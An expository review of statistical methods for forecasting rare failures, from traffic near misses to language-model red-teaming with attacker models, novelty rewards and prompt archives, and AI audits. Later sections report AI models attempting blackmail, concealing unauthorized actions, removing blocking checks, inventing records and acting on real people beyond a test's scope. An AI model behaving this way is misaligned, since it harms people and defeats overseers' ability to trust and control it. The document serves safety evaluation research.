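If $\xi$ is −0.2, the fitted tail ends 0.3 seconds before a crash, so a crash appears impossible. With 200 near misses, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.07, which is too large to tell −0.1 from 0.1 with any confidence, though the crash probabilities for these values differ by a factor of about 220. More near misses narrow the range of plausible values, so a tester who expects a smooth tail has good reason to collect many.

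### Predicting crashes from near misses

Songchitruksa and Tarko, in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, tried the method on right-angle collisions at intersections with traffic lights. They recorded eight hours of traffic at each intersection and measured how soon one vehicle reached a spot that another had just left. Their estimates had a "promising relationship" with past crash records. Åsljung, in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, applied the method to a 250,000 km field test and found that the estimated frequency of rear-end collisions was reasonable compared with crash statistics. Driving that distance without a collision would show only, at 95% confidence, that collisions happen no more than about once per 83,000 km.

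*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* cites studies in which extreme-value models predicted crash frequency more accurately than regression models. Extreme-value models estimate the ratio of near misses to crashes from how close the near misses came to being crashes, so the ratio can differ from one road to the next. They therefore avoid the weakest part of Heinrich's theory, its assumption that the ratio is fixed.

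The method probably works for rear-end collisions because a near miss and a crash can begin in the same way. *Modeling Lead-vehicle Kinematics For Rear-end Crash Scenario Generation* (2023) explains that when the car in front brakes, a near miss becomes a crash if the driver behind reacts a little more slowly or brakes less hard. *Road safety of passing maneuvers*, a study of overtaking, treats near misses and accidents as points on one scale. It notes that the method assumes the process behaves smoothly enough to extrapolate to levels nobody has observed.

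Agreement on one type of collision is weak evidence about others. An agent may brake well behind ordinary cars but fail to recognize an overturned truck. Its close calls with ordinary cars come from normal variation in braking, so a tail distribution fitted to them leaves out the risk of hitting the truck, however many close calls the tester collects.

### Forecasting rare behavior in language models

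Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used extreme value theory to predict chatbot failures that would appear only after far more use than their tests covered. The same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on another, so they measured each prompt $x$ by its elicitation probability $p(x)$, the chance that an answer shows the unwanted behavior. A prompt that doesn't produce that behavior in one test may have an elicitation probability of one in a million or one in three, and a pass-or-fail record would not distinguish between them.

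They converted this probability to a score,

$$\psi(x) = -\ln(-\ln p(x)).$$

The conversion stretches both ends of the range from 0 to 1. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.6, one of 50% has a score of 0.37, and one of 99% has a score of 4.6. In most experiments, the researchers chose one specific harmful sentence as the target. They could calculate its exact probability in one pass through the model, even when that probability was far too small to detect by repeated sampling.

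If the highest scores behave like those of a Gumbel distribution, the share of prompts $S(\psi)$ that score above $\psi$ shrinks exponentially, so its logarithm is a straight line:

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and ignored the rest. The score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds is then

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a},$$

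and reversing the conversion gives the elicitation probability, $p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$. This is their forecast for the most dangerous prompt among $n$.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the line fitted to the ten highest scores runs from −2.3 for one prompt in 100 to −1.7 for one in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in rarity adds 0.6 to the score, so $a \approx -3.84$ and $b \approx -13.43$. For 100,000 prompts,

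$$\psi_{100{,}000} = -\frac{11.51 - 13.43}{-3.84} \approx -0.5, \qquad p_{100{,}000} = e^{-e^{0.5}} \approx 0.19.$$

| One prompt in | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.3 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | −1.7 | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | −1.1 | 5% |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 40% |

The worst prompt in the test produced the harmful answer in about one of 240 attempts, but the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 prompts would produce it about 20% of the time. A slope estimated from ten scores can easily be wrong by a third. If each tenfold increase in the number of prompts adds 0.4 or 0.8 to the score instead of 0.6, with the score at one in 1,000 unchanged, the forecast becomes 9% or 33%.

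The worst prompt's score will also vary by chance. A sample of 100,000 prompts contains, on average, one that exceeds the one-in-100,000 score, but the probability that it contains at least one is about 63%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead calculates the probability that the worst of $n$ prompts exceeds a chosen threshold. In the example, one prompt in a million has an elicitation probability above 40%, so a sample of 100,000 has about a 10% chance of containing at least one such prompt.

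### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They divided the prompts into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000 that represented later use. The forecasts covered 10 to 900 times as many prompts as the tests. The answers came from two of Anthropic's Claude models and their base versions.

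In other experiments, a model received 100,000 different system prompts, the instructions that set up a chatbot for a particular job. It was then asked multiple-choice questions in which one answer was a misaligned action, such as resisting a shutdown or seeking more power.

The baseline fitted a bell curve to all the scores in the test set, not just the highest ten. Errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

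| Quantity | Straight-line fit | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, dangerous substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold, dangerous substances | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned answer | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned answer | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The straight line did better on every quantity in the table, which suggests that testers should base forecasts on the most severe results rather than typical ones. An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of 50. Across these experiments on the highest elicitation probability, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that share covers the same forecasts as the average error, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Increasing the test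 from 100 to 1,000 prompts reduced the straight line's error by 0.68 but the bell curve's by only 0.08.

For dangerous substances, the straight-line forecast was too low 34% of the time and the bell-curve forecast 72%. A forecast of the exact one-in-$n$ score would be too low 63% of the time, so the straight line, at 34%, clearly tended to overestimate. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the method has a built-in bias in this direction. It treats the highest test scores as somewhat less rare than, on average, they are, so scores seem to rise too quickly with rarity.

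The harmful-sentence target misses harmful answers that are worded differently, so Jones and colleagues also sampled answers repeatedly, usually 100 times per prompt, and checked them for a keyword. The forecast's average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that no later prompt would be worse than the worst one in the test. When no test prompt worked more than half the time but a later prompt did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

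They also used the forecasts to decide how to spend a test budget. The tester could generate prompts with a cheap model or with one that cost 10 to 100 times as much per prompt, and had to predict which would find the more dangerous prompt for the same money. Choices based on the forecasts were correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that was more often the better choice. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast-based choices were correct 79% of the time.

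A tester of robots can replace prompts with scenarios and the elicitation probability with the probability of failure, but the probability of failure is harder to measure. If the tester runs each of 1,000 scenarios ten times, a scenario that fails 0.4% of the time will usually show no failures. The tester then needs a graded measure of severity, such as the robot's smallest distance to a pedestrian.

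### When the straight line fails

Jones and colleagues assumed that test prompts and prompts in later use come from the same distribution. They did not study attackers who adapt their prompts to the model, and they warn that a test set may be too small to show how the extreme tail behaves.

Schwarzer and Niekum attribute some of the forecast error to noise, which affects every model, and some to curvature. The forecast is too low if the tail is heavier than exponential, because scores then rise faster than the line, and too high if the tail is lighter. The most dangerous error occurs when later use includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks, because the line then describes only the common inputs.

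They tested the method on real user prompts that had been flagged for toxic content, and defined the risk as the probability that the model's answer begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60. Jones and colleagues had mostly found overestimates, so even if the method forecasts well on one kind of input, its errors on another may run in the opposite direction.

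Schwarzer and Niekum also built an example with a reinforcement learning agent that moves across a grid to a goal. Most layouts have no traps, but about 0.15% contain many. A test set of 96 layouts has about an 87% chance of including none with traps, while 1,920 layouts in later use include about three with traps on average. The agent's mistakes on ordinary layouts are weak evidence of what it does among traps. The researchers designed the experiment to make the forecast fail, so it shows how the failure happens but not how often real agents have this problem.

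Their remedy is to train the agent until the forecast is accurate. In the grid, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 and made the agent's worst results less severe. But a predictable agent is not necessarily safe. In a related experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret. When the researchers left out a safeguard and divided the training prompts the same way each time, the forecast improved, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to more than 50%.

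### Telling which link holds

A tester can check for a common cause by taking a moderate failure from the archive and making it worse, changing one condition at a time, such as the car's speed or the weight of a pot. If the bump at 10 km/h grows steadily into a fatal crash at 50 km/h, the tester has reached the catastrophic failure directly from the moderate one. At 50 runs per failure, checking 40 failures takes 2,000 runs, a fifth of a 10,000-run budget. A negative result covers only the changes the tester tried, and small changes can miss the worst crash, as in the parked van example.

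To check for a shared tail, the tester can fit the curve to 1,000 random runs and compare its forecast with the worst of another 9,000. The estimate should also stay stable when the tester makes the threshold stricter. In the time-to-collision example with $\xi = 0$, about 74 of the 200 near misses should fall below 1.3 seconds, and the average shortfall should still be 0.2 seconds. If that average changes sharply, the data may mix different failure modes, and the tester should fit each one separately.

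These checks on the tail need random runs from the conditions expected in use. An archive holds only the most severe scenario from each cell, so a tail fitted to it would depend on the search method as much as on the agent's behavior. Moderate failures from a broad search can help a tester find common causes, but to estimate how rare a catastrophe is, the tester needs to set aside some runs for random testing or importance sampling with known weights.

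If a deep search finds a catastrophic failure, the tester can gradually bring its conditions closer to ordinary ones. If milder versions appear along the way, the tester might have anticipated the catastrophe from a map of moderate failures. If the failure disappears suddenly, it probably has a different mechanism from the moderate failures, and the tester would have had to look for it directly.

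No statistical check can rule out a separate mechanism that never appeared in the tests. Suppose such a mechanism causes a catastrophe in one run in a million. A test of 10,000 random runs will almost certainly miss it, and the forecast can still have a smooth tail and pass every check. Over 10 million runs in use, the catastrophe would happen about ten times. Schwarzer and Niekum make the same point about forecasting, that if results on common inputs carry little information about results on rare inputs, no forecaster given only the common inputs can predict the rare results.

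Evidence about such a mechanism must come from other sources, such as knowledge of how the agent works, records of weaker agents that failed more often, or a deep search. A search that finds nothing is reassuring only to the extent that it was likely to find the mechanism if it existed. If the tester thinks there is a 20% chance that the mechanism exists, and the search would find it half the time, an unsuccessful search lowers that chance only to 11%. Testers could plant flaws to estimate roughly how often the search succeeds, but the initial 20% remains a matter of judgment.

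## Breadth and depth in testing language-model agents

A language-model agent reads and writes text and can use tools such as a web browser or a command line. The tester controls what the agent reads, so a scenario may be a single prompt, a conversation in which the tester plays the user, or a long task with files, accounts and simulated colleagues. Someone testing a driving agent can move a parked van by ten centimeters and see what changes, but a prompt has no such coordinates to adjust. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are also about $10^{94}$ possible prompts of just 20 tokens. Search programs therefore usually have another language model write or rewrite the prompts.

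Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Component Testing* that the same starting state can lead to different runs, and that many failures come from how planning, memory and tools interact, not from one faulty part. They sorted 262 papers on validating agents by topic. Of these, 105 dealt mainly with how agents behave, and only 14 with whether a test result still holds after the agent's memory or software has changed. Their research agenda includes searching for whole sequences of events that end badly, which they call adversarial trajectory generation.

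A second language model, called a judge, often reads the run and scores how badly the agent behaved. A search for high scores may find prompts that mislead the judge even though the agent did nothing wrong, so people need to read the highest-scoring runs themselves.

### Why a search for success repeats one attack

In automated red teaming, a program called the attacker writes prompts meant to make the agent misbehave. Suppose a tester trains an attacker $\pi$ by reinforcement learning, with a reward $r(x)$ equal to how often prompt $x$ succeeds. The attacker learns to maximize

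$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[r(x)],$$

and the best it can do is write its most successful prompt every time. A second attack that works slightly less often only lowers the average.

The attacker quickly starts to repeat itself. Suppose attack A succeeds 60% of the time and attack B 50%, and the attacker starts by using them equally. In a simplified version of training, each round multiplies each attack's frequency by its success rate, so the ratio of A to B grows by a factor of 1.2 per round. After 20 rounds, A makes up about 97% of the prompts. A developer who reads 50 successful attacks will see B about once, even though B still works half the time.

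One remedy is to add a novelty reward:

$$r'(x) = r(x) + \beta\left[1 - \max_j \text{sim}(x, x_j)\right]$$

Here $x_1, x_2, \dots$ are the prompts the attacker has already written, and the similarity runs from 0 to 1. This works like the penalty for repeats in a deep search. With $\beta = 0.2$, a copy of attack A scores 0.6, so any completely unfamiliar attack that works more than 40% of the time scores higher. With $\beta = 0.7$, completely unfamiliar nonsense that never works scores 0.7, more than the copy. The similarity measure can also mislead the search, because two prompts with few words in common may use the same trick.

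Another remedy is to train the attacker to write each prompt in proportion to its reward:

$$\pi(x) = \frac{r(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x} r(x)$$

Researchers can do this with generative flow networks, or GFlowNets. For text, a common training rule makes the following error as small as possible, with $Z$ learned along the way:

$$\left(\ln Z + \ln \pi(x) - \ln r(x)\right)^2$$

If the attacker writes a prompt more often than its reward justifies, the error grows, and training makes the prompt rarer. Attacks A and B would end up with 55% and 45% of the prompts. But the rule applies to each prompt, not to each attack, and an attack may have many wordings. If A has 1,000 wordings and B has 10, all equally successful, about 99% of the prompts will use A.

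### Archives of prompts

An archive deals with this more directly, because a thousand wordings of one attack fall in the same cell, which keeps only the best one. Samvelyan's thesis uses such an archive in Rainbow Teaming, which applies the idea of MAP-Elites to prompts. The measures are features of the prompt, such as its style and the kind of harm it targets. With ten styles and ten kinds of harm, for example, the archive has 100 cells.

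A search takes a prompt from the archive and chooses a cell. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell, and the agent under test answers the new prompt. A judge compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell, and the search keeps whichever prompt drew the more harmful answer. In the joystick test, by contrast, the search changed a scenario at random and only then determined which cell it belonged to.

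Comparing answers in pairs also helps when many prompts succeed, because the judge can still pick the more harmful of two harmful answers. If the judge gave only a pass or a fail, the search could not improve on a cell's first success, just as a search in the joystick test could not improve on a timeout.

Samvelyan also used Rainbow Teaming to find weaknesses in factual question answering and cybersecurity, and trained models on the resulting prompts to make them more robust. The archive still depends on the list of categories, so a kind of harm missing from the list has no cell of its own.

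A success rate alone can make an archive look worse than it is. Suppose one attacker repeats attack A 1,000 times and succeeds 600 times. Another tries 100 different attacks ten times each, and 30 of them work half the time, for 150 successes. The first has a success rate of 60% and the second only 15%, but the second gives the developer up to 30 weaknesses to look into instead of one.

### When a fixed test meets a new search

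Developers often turn a broad collection of prompts into a fixed test and run it on every new version of a model or its defenses, such as filters that block dangerous requests or extra training that makes the model refuse them. Testers who favor adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defense, argue that passing a fixed test is weak evidence that a defense will stop an attacker who keeps trying.

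Suppose a defense fails on 1 in 500 prompts of the kind used in a test. It has a 37% chance of passing a 500-prompt test without a failure. But an attacker who tries 2,000 such prompts has a 98% chance of getting through at least once, even without learning anything between attempts. An adaptive attacker can also use the results of earlier attempts to concentrate on whatever comes closest to working.

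The repaired KataGo won every game against the old cyclic adversary but lost nearly half its games once that adversary had trained further. A tester who had replayed only the old attack would have concluded that the repair worked.

Language models have also done well on a known test after developers changed their training. *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (Exame, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 of 100 runs of a simulated office scenario. After Anthropic changed its training, several later models scored zero on the original evaluation. The company cautioned that the models' prior knowledge of the test could have influenced the result and that the improvement did not guarantee safety in other situations.

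A follow-up study used new scenarios selected to find failures. In one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took unauthorized actions in 19 of 20 runs and concealed them in 11. This shows how high a failure rate can be in a scenario that the older test did not include, but not that Anthropic's repair failed, since the model came from another company. The researchers warn against ranking models by these results, because they ran each model only 20 times in scenarios chosen to make models fail. Even a model with no failures in 20 runs could have a failure rate of up to 14% in that scenario.

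Automated attacks on defenses have also become stronger. In February 2026, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, announced an automated attack that it says works against the best-defended systems. But as with the trained opponents in Go and poker, a failed attack does not prove that the defense is strong.

### How laboratories and institutes divide their effort

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes both broad and deep testing. OpenAI runs fixed evaluations for failures it already knows about, and it monitors its models during training and in real use. It also gives auditor agents "considerable compute" to look for failures that are too rare, too unusual or too serious to wait for in normal use. An auditor changes the task or its surroundings, watches what the model does and adapts its next attempt.

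Each method covers a weakness of another. Fixed evaluations allow comparisons between models but include only the situations someone thought of. Real use covers a much wider range of tasks, but it changes from month to month, and monitors can miss bad behavior. The auditors have found models removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records to replace lost ones. When an auditor's deep search finds a failure that the fixed evaluations miss, OpenAI confirms it and builds a new fixed evaluation that takes little effort to run and checks for the failure in later models.

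Anthropic's main broad test is an automated audit. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a set of notes on the method, one language model investigates the model under test and another scores the result on about 30 kinds of behavior. The investigator can write the model's instructions, play the user, make up tool results, and rewind a conversation to try something else. Each tested model goes through 2,300 sessions, two for each of about 1,150 handwritten scenarios.

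This is a good way to find behavior common across many scenarios. Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time in 100 of the scenarios. With two sessions in each, the audit should produce about ten failures, and the chance of observing none is less than 1 in 10,000. If the model misbehaves 5% of the time in only one scenario, the chance of observing it is about 10%. Rewinding makes a session more like a short search than a single run, which improves these odds by an unknown amount.

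Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a similar distinction between pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behavior widely, and context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in some situations. Anthropic considers severe, undetected pervasive misalignment very unlikely, but for the context-dependent kind it claims instead that the expected harm is low. The report lists as a limitation that some context-dependent forms may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. A tester who worries about those forms has more reason to search deeply than to run another thousand broad sessions.

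Anthropic also does more concentrated testing. In one system card, the document a company publishes with a new model, Anthropic lists tests by outside groups and case studies of particular behaviors alongside the audit. These behaviors include reckless actions taken in pursuit of a user's goal. In another card, it lists outside red teams, adaptive attackers and a bug bounty, which pays people outside the company to find weaknesses.

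Broad and targeted tests can produce conflicting results about whether a new model is safer. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5.1 achieved the best result so far on an outside benchmark of hidden malicious instructions, but behaved slightly worse overall than an earlier model in the automated audit. Publishing only one of these results would be misleading. In the same document, Anthropic calls a test of influence campaigns inconclusive, partly because the test seems to have reached its ceiling and partly because its targets were simulated people.

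Some broad testing requires no new runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of the company's records for cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases. It missed a set of transcripts that the company had not known involved internet access, and that set contained a fourth case. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, and a language model reviewed those. The larger scan found the same four cases and no others as serious.

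The first scan missed the fourth case because of how the company chose the transcripts, so more computing time on the same set would not have helped. Even 481 million transcripts show only what the models did in situations that came up.

UK AISI wants both broader and deeper testing. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, though two of the models often refused to take part in the research. UK AISI notes that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. Such moments may be rare in ordinary scenarios, so the institute considers methods that optimize for failures an important next step, provided the scenarios stay realistic. It also plans to cover more scenarios.

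### What 122 runs can show

In August 2026, UK AISI's *Incident Report* gave the results of 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve cybersecurity challenges in simulated networks. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 runs, an agent took actions on the real internet that went beyond the test, some directed at real people, though the institute found no resulting harm.

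The report counts 19 actions in those 10 runs, but most came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. Treating them as 19 independent failures would count the same fault repeatedly, so the number of runs is a better basis for a failure rate. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the nine.

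| Model | Runs | Runs with such actions | Share | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | below 7% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4% to 15% |

(The ranges follow from the counts on the assumption that the runs are independent.)

These numbers show that the behavior was not a one-off for Mythos 5. The difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is also larger than chance would usually produce (p ≈ 0.02). The evidence is much weaker for the other five models, which averaged about nine runs each. A model that misbehaves in 28% of its runs still has a 5% chance of completing nine without misbehaving.

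For behavior that never appeared, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 3/122, or about 2.5%. An action worse than any in the report could happen in one run in 40 under the same conditions, and the test would still have had a 5% chance of missing it. At one in 40, a million such runs would produce 25,000 cases. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without the behavior.

Measuring an improvement also takes more runs than this. If a new version of Mythos 5 cut the rate from about 21% to 10%, a tester would need about 170 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

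The independence assumption isn't quite right either. Some agents found and reused things that earlier agents had left online, so one run could make similar behavior more likely in later runs. The true ranges are probably wider than those in the table.

The figures also apply to only two simulated networks. UK AISI would learn little about how the models behave in an office or a hospital by repeating the same tests. Some runs had faulty instructions that made the challenge appear impossible without going beyond the permitted scope, and UK AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. But some agents broke the rules even when they had the instructions they needed. UK AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behavior is in other settings.

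An audit with 1,150 scenarios is much broader, but it could easily have missed this behavior. Even if one of its scenarios were as likely to trigger the behavior as these challenges were for Mythos 5, two sessions would have only about a 37% chance of showing it. After the discovery, UK AISI searched its own records for similar cases. It has scanned about 40,000 earlier transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

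### Replays and test awareness

Once a broad test finds something serious, testers can study it in depth. Anthropic restarted one of the runs from a point just before the agent took its most harmful action. In these replays, Mythos 5 took that action 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

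Replays give much more information about one decision than a fresh set of full runs would, because every replay reaches it. But the 83% applies only to runs that have reached that decision, so it is not the model's overall failure rate. If Mythos 5 reached a similar point in 5% of its runs, this path would lead to the harmful action in about 4% of all runs. Comparisons with other models are also limited, because the replay puts them in a situation that Mythos 5 created and that they might never have reached by themselves.

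UK AISI rebuilt the test as a simulation and varied it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often went ahead even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. It also often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people were part of the simulation. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. The absence of failures in five models in the original 122 runs is therefore weak evidence that the behavior is peculiar to one developer.

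A robot arm behaves the same way whether or not the bottles are part of a test, but a language model may recognize a test and act differently. Deep search can make this worse, because its scenarios tend to become stranger as severity rises. Broad audits have the problem too. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5.2's internal workings linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. Discussing these figures in the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

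Tests can overstate or understate how often a model fails in real use. OpenAI compared how models responded to warnings in both settings. Models that often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in tests, so the tests overstated the problem for them. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, which suggests that fixed tests can still rank models even when the failure rates they measure are inaccurate.

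The same uncertainty affects the follow-up to the 122 runs. Anthropic and UK AISI both found the behavior far less often in newer models, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic suggests better training may have contributed, while UK AISI says it cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognized the test. Thousands more runs of the same simulation would measure the new rate more precisely but would not settle the disagreement, because a model that recognizes the test once will probably recognize it every time.
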